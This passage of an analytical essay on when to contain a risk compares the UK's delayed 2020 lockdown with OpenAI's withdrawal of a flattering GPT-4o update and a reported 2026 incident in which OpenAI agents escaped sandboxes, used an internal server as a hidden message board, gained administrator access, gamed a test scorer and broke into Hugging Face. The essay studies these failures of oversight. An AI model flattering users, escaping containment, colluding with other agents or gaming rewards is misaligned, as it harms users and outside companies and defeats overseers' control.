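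On 16 March the government announced voluntary measures, which the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* describes as social distancing and the isolation of people with symptoms together with their households. Such steps had been a standard part of pandemic planning since 2004, according to the UK government's *Chapter 8*, an account of measures other than drugs and vaccines.

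*Discussion on London lockdown* (2020) records that two days later the government's scientific advisory group, SAGE, considered tighter restrictions, up to a lockdown of the capital. London's epidemic was about two weeks ahead of most of the country's, so a regional lockdown was a serious alternative to a national one. The government ordered a national lockdown on 23 March. Hallett accepts that ministers had no choice by then, but adds that "it was through their own acts and omissions that they had no choice".

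### Growth with a lag

If infections double every three days, a delay of d days multiplies them by 2^(d/3), which is about five for a week and ten for ten days. The real growth rate was probably a little lower. Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, found that confirmed cases in England grew by about 21% a day at first, then by about 6% a day, and fell by 3% to 4% a day under lockdown. They attribute the slower growth before lockdown to the voluntary measures.

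| Daily growth | Doubling time | Multiple after 7 days | After 10 days | After 21 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 3 days | 5.0 | 10 | 128 |
| 21% (before the measures took effect) | 3.6 days | 3.8 | 6.7 | 55 |
| 6% (under voluntary measures) | 12 days | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

The last column shows why deaths are a poor guide to the size of an epidemic. Suppose people who die of the virus die about three weeks after catching it. Since about one infection in a hundred is fatal, the first death suggests about 100 people had caught the virus three weeks earlier. If infections have doubled every three days since then, the total is now 12,800, and if they have grown by 21% a day, it is about 5,500. A single death is too few for a good estimate, because an early patient may have been unlucky, but the same ratio of infections to deaths applies when there are hundreds of deaths.

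On these assumptions, at the faster rate, about 127 more people would have died even if all transmission had stopped on the day of the first death. A virus that seems to have done no serious harm yet may therefore already have infected people who will die from it. Liski and Salanié's legacy of the past is harm of this kind, though here containment could still prevent every later infection.

If infections double every three days, a government that uses a death count as its threshold would have to stop the spread when it had counted only about 78 deaths to keep the final toll below 10,000. If it also needed a week to decide and act, it would have to start at about 16.

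Officials also have to wait to see whether a measure is working. In the data Arnold and colleagues used, cases did not begin to fall until 10 to 14 days after the lockdown started. The government replaced the voluntary measures after only a week, which was probably too soon to judge them. Waiting two weeks would have been dangerous if the measures did nothing, because infections growing at 21% a day increase 14-fold in that time, compared with 2.3-fold at 6% a day.

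### Light measures a week earlier

Hallett says governments should avoid national lockdowns if at all possible. She concludes that if the restrictions of 16 March had come earlier, when there were fewer cases, the lockdown might have been shorter or even, "conceivably", unnecessary. At the very least, there would have been time to find out what the restrictions achieved.

The growth rates above give a rough idea of how much each measure mattered. Bringing only the voluntary measures forward by a week would have replaced a week of 3.8-fold growth with a week of 1.5-fold growth, leaving about 60% fewer infections when the lockdown took effect on its original date. Bringing only the lockdown forward would have removed a week of 1.5-fold growth, reducing infections by about a third. Doing both gives a 74% reduction, the same reduction in cases that Arnold and colleagues found in their simulations.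 Most of the benefit of acting a week earlier could therefore have come from the voluntary measures, which were less disruptive than the lockdown.

This is good evidence that light measures would have made a later lockdown shorter, but weaker evidence that they would have made it unnecessary. Cases growing by 6% a day still double every 12 days. Knock and colleagues estimate that each infected person at first infected 2.8 others, and that only national lockdowns consistently brought this number below one. Avoiding a lockdown would probably have required adding stricter rules or much better testing and tracing to the voluntary measures.

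Events in the autumn of 2020 partly support Hallett. Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures, and she credits them with avoiding a nationwide lockdown there that season. England limited gatherings to six people and then introduced regional tiers of restrictions, but infections kept rising and it entered a second lockdown on 5 November. Hallett thinks a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in late September or early October might have shortened the November lockdown or even made it unnecessary.

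By then the governments had more tests and better data, and scientists had been predicting a second wave since early in the pandemic. Ministers delayed anyway, so a lack of information cannot fully explain the delay in March.

### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

According to Hallett, locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by 48%, or about 23,000. The figure comes from the model by Knock and colleagues, which follows infections in care homes, hospitals and the wider community in each of seven regions. They fitted it to records of deaths, hospital patients, virus tests and antibody surveys, then simulated the epidemic with different lockdown dates.

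| Lockdown in the model | Deaths in the first wave | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| A week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| On 23 March | 48,600 | |
| A week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

The range for the earlier lockdown implies that it would have saved between about 10,000 and 33,000 lives. Another week of waiting would have added about 84,000 deaths, nearly four times as many as the previous week's delay added, because more people were already infected and spreading the virus.

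Arnold and colleagues reached a higher figure by a simpler method. They applied the growth rates to confirmed cases, moved both the voluntary measures and the lockdown a week earlier, and assumed that the same share of confirmed patients would die. They estimated that there would have been 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June, including 21,000 fewer in hospitals. They trust the hospital figure more, because the measures would have done less to protect care homes. Knock and colleagues found that infections in care homes kept rising after the lockdown began, and that care homes accounted for 28% of deaths by August.

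None of these figures covers the whole pandemic. Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave because fewer people would have been immune, although earlier restrictions in the autumn could have prevented it. Even with an earlier lockdown, some of the 23,000 might have died later in the year.

### What the model moved

In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation criticised how the Inquiry had presented the estimate. Its *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026) objects that the executive summary was too certain in saying that modelling had "established" that deaths "would have been reduced" by 48%. The regulator did not dispute the Inquiry's conclusions about timing.

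More importantly, the regulator also found that the summary attributed the 23,000 avoided deaths to an earlier mandatory lockdown, but Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, confirmed that the model had moved the voluntary measures a week earlier too. At the growth rates above, moving the lockdown alone would have achieved less than half of the reduction in infections. The figure of 23,000 is therefore probably a considerable overestimate of the deaths caused by delaying the legal order, though it is still valid as an estimate of the deaths caused by taking all the measures a week late.

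In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* (2026), the Inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive, but said that the main report used more careful wording and that Hallett's finding rested on all the evidence, including a consensus among witnesses that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports a harsher criticism from Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, who argue that the Inquiry presented speculative modelling as settled fact. Their criticism of the summary is fair, but its poor wording doesn't show that the delay was harmless.

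A deeper objection is that people had begun to protect themselves before anyone told them to. The dates in Arnold and colleagues' study give this some support. Growth in cases slowed between 20 and 23 March, only three to six days after the voluntary measures began, whereas the lockdown took 10 to 14 days to affect the same data. If changes in behaviour always took that long to show up, the change behind the first slowdown happened between 6 and 13 March, before the voluntary measures were announced on the 16th. People may have been reacting to the news from Italy or to the advice to isolate.

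If so, ministers could not have brought that change forward by a full week just by making their announcement sooner, and both studies overstate the benefit of acting earlier. People might also have become cautious enough to end the growth without an order. Nobody can tell from the evidence from England whether they would have, because the lockdown came first. Ministers could not have relied on this in March, because the lag still hid the effects of any new caution.

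### The costs of lockdown

Hallett writes that the lockdowns of 2020 and 2021 saved lives but "left lasting scars". They brought ordinary childhood to a halt, delayed the diagnosis of other illnesses and harmed people's mental health. These harms are a strong argument against locking down at all, but a much weaker one against locking down sooner. Arnold and colleagues estimate that acting a week earlier would have cut the time needed in full lockdown from 69 days to 35. When cases fall by only 3% to 4% a day, undoing a week of 21% daily growth takes five or six weeks.

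We can therefore apply the rule for two irreversible harms to days of lockdown, without counting deaths. Suppose that an unnecessary lockdown would last 14 days before officials realised their mistake, and that a necessary one would be 34 days shorter if it began a week earlier. The government should then act early if the probability that it will need a lockdown is above 14/(14 + 34), or 29%. By mid-March its advisers were warning of an unacceptable loss of life, so the probability was surely higher than that. Somebody who would have refused a lockdown in any circumstances cannot use this calculation and has to compare the harms of lockdown with the deaths directly.

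### Options in an epidemic

The firm in the investment problem keeps its options open by waiting, but a government in an epidemic may keep more of them open by acting, since it can lift a lockdown but cannot reverse an infection. *Counting the costs of COVID-19* (2020) makes this argument in reply to criticism by Miles and colleagues. A country with few infections in mid-September can still benefit from later improvements in treatment, while one with a raging epidemic has lost much of that chance. The size of the benefit is uncertain, but the paper calls it "irrational" to count it as zero.

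The benefit would disappear if treatment never improved and the same share of people caught the virus in the end, because a lockdown would then only delay the deaths. The paper calls both assumptions unrealistic. Treatment had already improved by the summer, and the share of people infected depends on the course of the epidemic. In support of the first point, Knock and colleagues later estimated that the share of infections that were fatal fell from 1% to 0.79% during the first wave. An infection postponed to the end of the wave was therefore about a fifth less likely to kill, and vaccination began in December.

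*Epidemiologically and Socio-economically Optimal Policies via Bayesian Optimization* (2020) simulates an epidemic in which waiting before locking down works better than starting immediately. The simulation allows one lockdown of 30 time steps, and the only goal is to make the peak of infections as low as possible. The best time to start is step 33, which lowers the peak from about 15,500 cases to 8,200. If the lockdown starts too early, it ends while most people can still catch the virus, and the epidemic resumes.

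The planner in this model learns nothing while waiting and cannot extend or repeat the lockdown, so this is not a real-options model. It shows that a government with only one short lockdown available should wait for the right moment to use it. British ministers could extend their lockdown, and they imposed further ones in November 2020 and January 2021.

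## GPT-4o in 2025: a flattering model released and withdrawn

A company that updates an AI model can usually undo the change if it has kept the previous version, whereas British ministers in March 2020 could not return the country to where it had been a week earlier. OpenAI undid an update in April 2025, after it made GPT-4o, then the default model in the company's chatbot ChatGPT, praise and agree with users to an absurd degree. This behaviour is called sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI withdrew the update within about five days of beginning its release. In August it tried to withdraw GPT-4o altogether, but gave way the next day after users protested.

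### Training on approval

OpenAI trains each update by rewarding the model for answers that score well on several signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and popular with users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

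Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and conversation, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who received the new version liked it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that this version, known inside the company as HH, also made people more likely to come back every day.

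But some of the expert testers who spend time talking to each new model told OpenAI that HH "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, so it had to choose between this impression and the favourable figures. It released HH because the trial users had liked it, and a week later called this the wrong decision.

Accounts differ on how vague the impression was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more worried about tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in extravagant language, and opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a specific complaint before the launch that it could have tested.

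### An impression against the figures

People tend to like flattery, so results from this trial were little help in distinguishing a flattering model from a sound one, even though a trial with many users is normally better evidence than the taste of a few employees. If 80% of sound updates and 90% of flattering ones do well in such trials, a good result slightly raises the odds that the model is flattering, multiplying them by 1.125.

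OpenAI had rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up ratings, then used the same kind of ratings in the trial to help judge whether the model had improved. Using them again mostly checked whether the training had worked. The offline tests could miss flattery because a model can solve equations equally well whether or not it flatters the user.

The testers' unease was less precise but probably more informative. Suppose 5% of updates have a serious behavioural fault, and testers complain about 60% of the faulty updates and 15% of the sound ones. A complaint then multiplies the odds of a fault by four, raising its probability from 5% to 17%. If the fault is flattery, the good trial result raises the probability further, to 19%.

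These error rates are invented, and OpenAI has published no record of how often its testers' earlier complaints proved right. If testers also complained about 60% of sound updates, their complaints would not help distinguish bad updates from sound ones. A company can learn how reliable its testers' complaints are by recording their concerns before each launch and checking them a month later. Without such a record, managers will tend to trust the figures because they look more objective, even when the figures measure the wrong thing.

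### What a week would have cost

Holding back the update would have been a pause, and users would have lost little by waiting, because the previous version was already running and OpenAI expected the change to be fairly subtle. The company had released five major updates in about fifty weeks, so a one-week delay would have been about a tenth of the usual gap between updates.

If the probability of a fault was 19%, a delay that was certain to reveal it would have been worthwhile as long as a bad launch was more than about five times as bad as the delay, even though four in five such delays would prove unnecessary. The launch was probably worse than that, even without counting any harm to users. OpenAI lost the improvements it had been in a hurry to release, and several teams had to stop and find out what had gone wrong.

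Another week of the same trial would only have produced more approval. OpenAI needed a test that a flattering model would fail. Testers could have given both versions weak business plans, presented each plan sometimes as the user's own and sometimes as a stranger's, and counted how often each version praised it. After the release, a user did something similar as a joke, asking ChatGPT about a "soggy cereal cafe", and it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

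Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, agrees in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company should have had such tests, and he also asks what they would have shown. That depends partly on the pass mark. Comparing HH with the previous version would probably have shown that HH was worse, but not whether the previous version was acceptable.

OpenAI could also have kept HH in its small trial while it investigated, which would have been partial containment. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts the number of weekly users at 500 million. If the trial had included 1% of them, it would have exposed 5 million people to the flattering model instead of 500 million. In the same statement, OpenAI admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback. Asking trial users a week later whether the advice had been any good might have revealed problems that their first reactions did not.

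### Withdrawal in five days

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained immediately, and staff watched the early reactions for two days. By Sunday it was clear the model was misbehaving. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid new faults. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reports that on Tuesday the rollback was complete for free users and still under way for paying ones.

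Leverage was near its maximum. A working replacement was ready, no one had built habits around a version that was a few days old, and many users were asking for its removal. In the server example with 90% leverage, cutting the loss from containing from 10 to 1 lowers the threshold for containing from 29% to about 4%.

By that standard, OpenAI waited too long, though not by much. The first wave of complaints, after the testers' warning, should have raised the probability well above 4%, and engineers could have changed the system prompt on Friday night. OpenAI later said the model could fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. Restoring the old version could not undo anything users had done on the new one's advice.

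### The version underneath

The version OpenAI restored, known as GG, dated from late March and was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back any further because it would lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. An operator can roll back a model easily only until doing so would remove improvements it wants to keep.

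OpenAI had received warnings about GPT-4o before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders got puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into the emails. But the company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not for signs of psychological distress, so OpenAI could not tell how common such conversations were.

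Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Cases collected by reporters can't show how many of the crises another model would have prevented, or how many involved GG, but they suggest that the conspicuous fault was not the only dangerous one. After the rollback, GPT-4o remained the default model for another 100 days. OPM had made a similar mistake when it expelled the intruder it was watching and missed a second one.

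### Removal and return

On 7 August OpenAI made its new model GPT-5 the default. It was less validating, and a team that included Stanford psychiatrists later found it better at detecting mental health problems. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) notes that there was no transition period. The next day Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users could select it, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

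Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, gives the dates needed to compare OpenAI's three withdrawals.

| What OpenAI withdrew | How long it had been available | Notice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The April 2025 update | Up to five days | None | It stayed withdrawn |
| GPT-4o, in August 2025 | 451 days, all as the default model | None | It returned for paying users within days |
| GPT-4o, in February 2026 | 641 days since its launch | 15 days | It stayed withdrawn |

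OpenAI could switch off the model just as easily in August as in April, but by August doing so had greater drawbacks, which is how control usually weakens in Collingridge's dilemma. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes Altman's admission that the company had "for sure underestimated" how much people valued some of the old model's traits.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 protest posts from that week. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% said they depended on it for work or other practical tasks. The 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show why people protested but not how many users felt the same way.

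Lai also found that posts complaining about a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to make claims about users' rights (28% against 15%), but not significantly more likely to express grief. Some of the anger may therefore have been about the lack of warning, which OpenAI could have given. But warning alone was evidently not enough to prevent protest. In the 61,846 posts that Wu collected up to March 2026, protest peaked around the final retirement, which users had known about for two weeks.

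*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capabilities. It also repeats a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make attachment itself a safety problem. Wu's figures only partly support the first claim. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a relationship, but 28% argued that nothing else could adequately replace it.

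In the server example, if dependence raised the loss from containing the system from 10 to 40, the threshold would rise from 29% to 62%. Some of that loss would fall on people who lose a source of comfort, and unlike a lost subscription, it isn't partly offset by a competitor's gain. One user told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide.

Users' attachment to a model may also be a sign of danger. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since unhappy people may talk to a chatbot more. But if it did, the users most hurt by losing the model are often also the ones most at risk from using it. In that case, the longer an operator waits for clearer evidence of harm, the more containing the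 model will hurt users.

### Getting leverage back

GPT-4o's final retirement shows that an operator can recover leverage, though slowly. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that it would switch sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. This partial containment also drew protests. OpenAI also gave later models a warmer style and let users adjust it. When OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, it explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

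The 0.1% figure understates how many people wanted GPT-4o. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, notes that only customers paying at least $20 a month could use the model, and they had to select it again for every new chat. Even 0.1% could mean hundreds of thousands of people, and more than 20,000 people signed petitions. Still, the figure is a fair guide to how little OpenAI itself stood to lose by February.

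OpenAI retired GPT-4o partly because it had found the model's potential for harm hard to contain, according to people briefed on the decision. This suggests that redirecting sensitive conversations had not been enough. By then a judge had ruled that 13 lawsuits against the company over suicides, attempted suicides, mental breakdowns and a killing should be combined. The courts had not decided what part ChatGPT played in these cases, but OpenAI's reversal of the August removal had kept GPT-4o in use for another six months.

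*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users worked around the retirement by making their own substitutes. Software developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface. Four days after the retirement, however, OpenAI removed the version there that was updated to match the one in ChatGPT. The newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024, before the flattering updates.

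### Promises about later releases

In May 2025 OpenAI promised that behaviour problems could block a launch even when user trials looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

On 6 June 2025 OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced that the company had withdrawn an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. This time OpenAI noticed the problem without a wave of public mockery, but still only after the launch.

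OpenAI has announced many small updates, though usually without listing limitations. In May 2026 its note on an update to GPT-5.5 Instant mentioned only clearer, more natural answers and the removal of a feature. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes an OpenAI research lead saying that the update also reduced sycophancy. The company seems to be tracking the problem, but users could not learn this from the official note. OpenAI also reduced a model's thinking time on 10 January 2026, cut one setting by mistake, and explained both changes in a note dated 4 February.

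OpenAI has given longer notice before retiring models. It gave 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* records a month's notice in November 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the release notes up to August 2026 do not mention any trials with volunteers, which OpenAI had promised only "in some cases".

The most important promise is the hardest to check, because release notes list only the updates a company has released, not those that testers stopped. OpenAI still has a strong incentive to favour updates that people enjoy. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

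## OpenAI's agents in 2026: early warnings before a break-in

OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite a vague warning from its testers. In 2026 the company had much more specific warnings about its agents, AI models that work through long tasks on their own by running code and using software tools. In late May a team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. Staff found further signs of trouble on 27 June but let the tests continue. They found more on 5 July and restarted the tests two days later. Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own models were responsible.

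OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives exact times for many of these events. The best check on it is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI limited their review to events from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own investigation and remedies. The researchers saw only one agent's record from before 6 July. They can therefore confirm much of what the agents did in July, but OpenAI is the only source for what its staff knew. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Forlini points out that OpenAI's report omits the exact instructions its researchers gave the agents.

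### Two months of warnings

OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes meant to isolate them from one another and, for many tasks, from the internet. The agents could install software from a server inside the company. In May, some agents in training were given tasks that required files they could not get, and one of them left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the server.

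On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software, gained administrator access to the server. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alert about probing inside the network. Responders traced the probing to the test and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop.

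Late on 4 July, the agents used the server so heavily that it crashed. Responders then discovered the administrator access, took the server offline, blocked the flaw and built a replacement, which also cleared the message board. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July. Soon after midnight, agents were on the internet again, and OpenAI says they got out through a separate, previously unknown flaw.

According to METR, about 1,200 agents used a new message board over the next few days, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how to fool the test's automated scorer. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of source code. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, writing as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data.

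| Date in 2026 | What staff knew | Who knew | What stopping would have involved | What further watching taught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet | One internal team | Interrupting training runs, or cutting them off from the server | Little that reached the leaders who handled the later incident |
| 27 June | Agents taking a test were probing the network and using a message board | On-call responders | Ending one test run | Eight days later, that agents had administrator access |
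| 5 July | Agents had taken control of the server | Responders and their leaders | Pausing the tests, which OpenAI did for two days | Nothing about why the agents had done it |
| 7 July | Engineers had blocked the flaw | The same leaders | Extending the pause | That agents could find another way out and attack an outside company |
| 19 July | Unusual use of internal credentials came from the same test | Responders, then executives | Ending every run of the test, which OpenAI began that day | How far agents could get inside OpenAI in an afternoon |
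| 25 July | Agents had broken into both companies | The whole company | Ending all training and use of the model, which OpenAI did | OpenAI studied stored records instead |

OpenAI gives no figures for what an earlier stop would have cost, but the fourth column suggests the cost rose steeply. In June, stopping one test run might have been enough. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company later paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on its latest models. This caused significant costs and delays, and the largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI also delayed the release of Astra, its next model.

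OpenAI could still have halted the attack midway by stopping the agents, but nobody there knew that there was anything to stop. METR found that a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same time, at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. METR does not know why, but thinks an outside process probably ended their runs. Activity on the message board had already fallen a long way when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

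### What the leaders did not hear

One team had seen an agent using the message board in May, and the on-call responders had identified the board on 27 June. But OpenAI says the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders who handled the 5 July incident.

Watching has value only if somebody who can contain the system learns what the watchers have seen. To put this into the server example, suppose that each alarm reaches that person with probability r. Never containing anything has an expected cost of 20.5. The fallible signal, which catches 80% of dangers, lowers this by 12.7 if every alarm gets through and leverage is 90%. The expected cost of watching is therefore

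20.5 − 12.7r.

If no alarm gets through, watching has the same result as never containing, however good the sensors are. Containing at once means a loss of 10, so watching is better only if r, the share of alarms that get through, is above 83%. Two handovers that each succeed 90% of the time fall short of this, because together they deliver only 81% of alarms.

Teams can also make the wrong decision when evidence is scattered among them, even if each team reasons correctly. Suppose the probability of danger starts at 10%, and three teams each make one independent observation that is three times as likely if the agents are dangerous as if they are safe. Each team should then estimate the probability at 25%, which is below the 29% threshold, and keep watching. Somebody who knew all three observations would estimate it at 75% and contain the agents. At OpenAI, the later signs partly grew out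 of the earlier ones, so they should count for less than three independent observations, but even two would have raised the estimate to 50%.

OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June. One plausible reason is that security staff mostly look for outsiders, so the alert seemed harmless once they had traced the probing to a test in which models are meant to hack. That discovery made a human intruder less likely, but it also meant that models were hacking things outside their test. OpenAI concedes that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

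OpenAI's technical report says that with hindsight some of these early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary published the same day says that they should have.

### The restart on 7 July

Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI did stop its tests on 5 July, but the attack still happened because OpenAI restarted them before anyone understood why the agents had taken over the server.

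The responders treated the takeover as a fault in the server. They blocked the flaw and reported it to the software's developer, which was necessary, but the agents still had the same reasons to look for flaws. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) warns that lifting containment before neutralising the threat restores the earlier conditions. The warning concerns catastrophes in which regaining control of an AI system is extremely costly, but the same reasoning applies to a pause in a test.

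Relying on closing one hole was risky because there were so many agents. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them after the restart. Suppose there were 20,000, each with an independent one in 10,000 chance of finding a new way out. The chance that at least one would succeed is then 1 − (0.9999)^20,000, or about 86%. OpenAI had cleared the old message board, but agents had a new one within a day, so an agent that found a way out could tell the others.

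A longer pause would have lost little information. The xz backdoor that Freund discovered was hard to detect on a machine that was not running normally, but these agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and OpenAI had kept the old server's storage. Much of the eventual explanation came from reading records. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the July message board. Agents that had learned not to give up looked for other ways to pass the tasks they could not complete.

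The same pattern had already appeared in May, when the first notes came from agents that needed files they could not reach. Someone who read those notes during the pause could have guessed that a test full of near-impossible tasks would produce more of the same. OpenAI could then have removed the unsolved tasks, or cut the agents off from the shared server altogether, before restarting the tests.

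METR's investigation is a rough guide to how long such an inquiry takes. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in computing credits. They knew which week to examine, and they relied on AI agents that made mistakes, so staff who began with an unexplained crash might have needed longer. But the model that led the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so delaying its tests by a few weeks would not by itself have delayed a product's release.

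### Training while the staff watched

OpenAI's agents were changing, whereas most of the calculations so far assume that a system is dangerous or harmless from the start and that watching only reveals which it is. In May and June, the company began training the model that later led the attack. OpenAI says that the agents that built the July message board "had been trained during the window" when the earlier board and the unintended internet access existed.

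Training can strengthen such habits because it rewards results. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI later searched the records of one training run and found that agents had probed systems outside their tasks more often as the run went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

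An operator can allow for this in the same way that Hammar and Stadler's defender allows for an intrusion that may begin at any time. Suppose that the model has a 10% chance of being dangerous on 26 May, and that each further week of training has a 5% chance of making a harmless model dangerous. By 7 July, six weeks later, the probability is

1 − 0.9 × 0.95⁶ = 34%.

The probability passes the 29% threshold during the fifth week, even with no new alerts. An operator who keeps watching a system in training must therefore collect reassuring evidence just to keep the probability from rising.

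OpenAI's findings do not prove that the weeks of watching caused the break-in. They show that bad habits grew during training, but a model trained without the message board might have learned similar habits from other tasks. OpenAI thinks the agents' tendency to collaborate began when legitimate training gave them a tool for working together, and that later rewards strengthened it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, also took part in the attack, though METR estimates that it made up only about 5% of the agents involved.

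Even so, the change affects what the operator needs to contain. On 27 June the on-call staff considered stopping a test, but the training runs would have continued. OpenAI could have continued those runs more safely by cutting them off from the server, or by giving no reward for any attempt in which an agent had communicated without permission. Either step would have provided partial containment and taken much less work than what the company had to do in July.

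Ending the first agents' runs did not remove the access material left over from their attack. On 19 July, agents from a different model found it during a separate test and used it to regain administrator rights. OpenAI eventually rebuilt the affected systems and withdrew the server from this part of its research.

### Alerts that came to nothing

When the alert came on 27 June, the on-call staff did not know, as readers now do, that a break-in would follow two weeks later. They may have seen many similar alerts that came to nothing, but OpenAI has not published how many there were. Several researchers told METR that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, so a message board by itself was probably common and a weak sign of an attack on another company.

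In the server example, ending a single test loses little, so suppose that the loss from containment is 1 instead of 10. With 90% leverage, the threshold for containment is then 1/26, or about 4%. The staff were right to let the run continue if one such alert in 100 came before serious harm, but they should have stopped it if the figure was one in ten. Nobody outside the company can say which figure is closer to the truth without a count of how often such alerts came before serious harm.

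The restart is harder to defend, because by 7 July the leaders knew that agents had taken control of an internal server, which was surely much rarer than a message board. The tests had already stopped, so waiting would only have made the delay longer. This criticism relies on what the leaders knew at the time, so it would be just as fair if the agents had never reached Hugging Face.

Hindsight also affects OpenAI's claim about its new monitoring. OpenAI says in its summary that its present system, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That system did not cover these tests in July. But OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour, so a test on the same incident is weak evidence of how well they would catch something new.

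The public cases are also a biased sample. If only one of 100 alerts is followed by a break-in, an investigator who starts from the break-in will find an ignored warning but miss the 99 that were not followed by one. The public learned of this case because the victim, Hugging Face, announced it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI recognised the models as its own.

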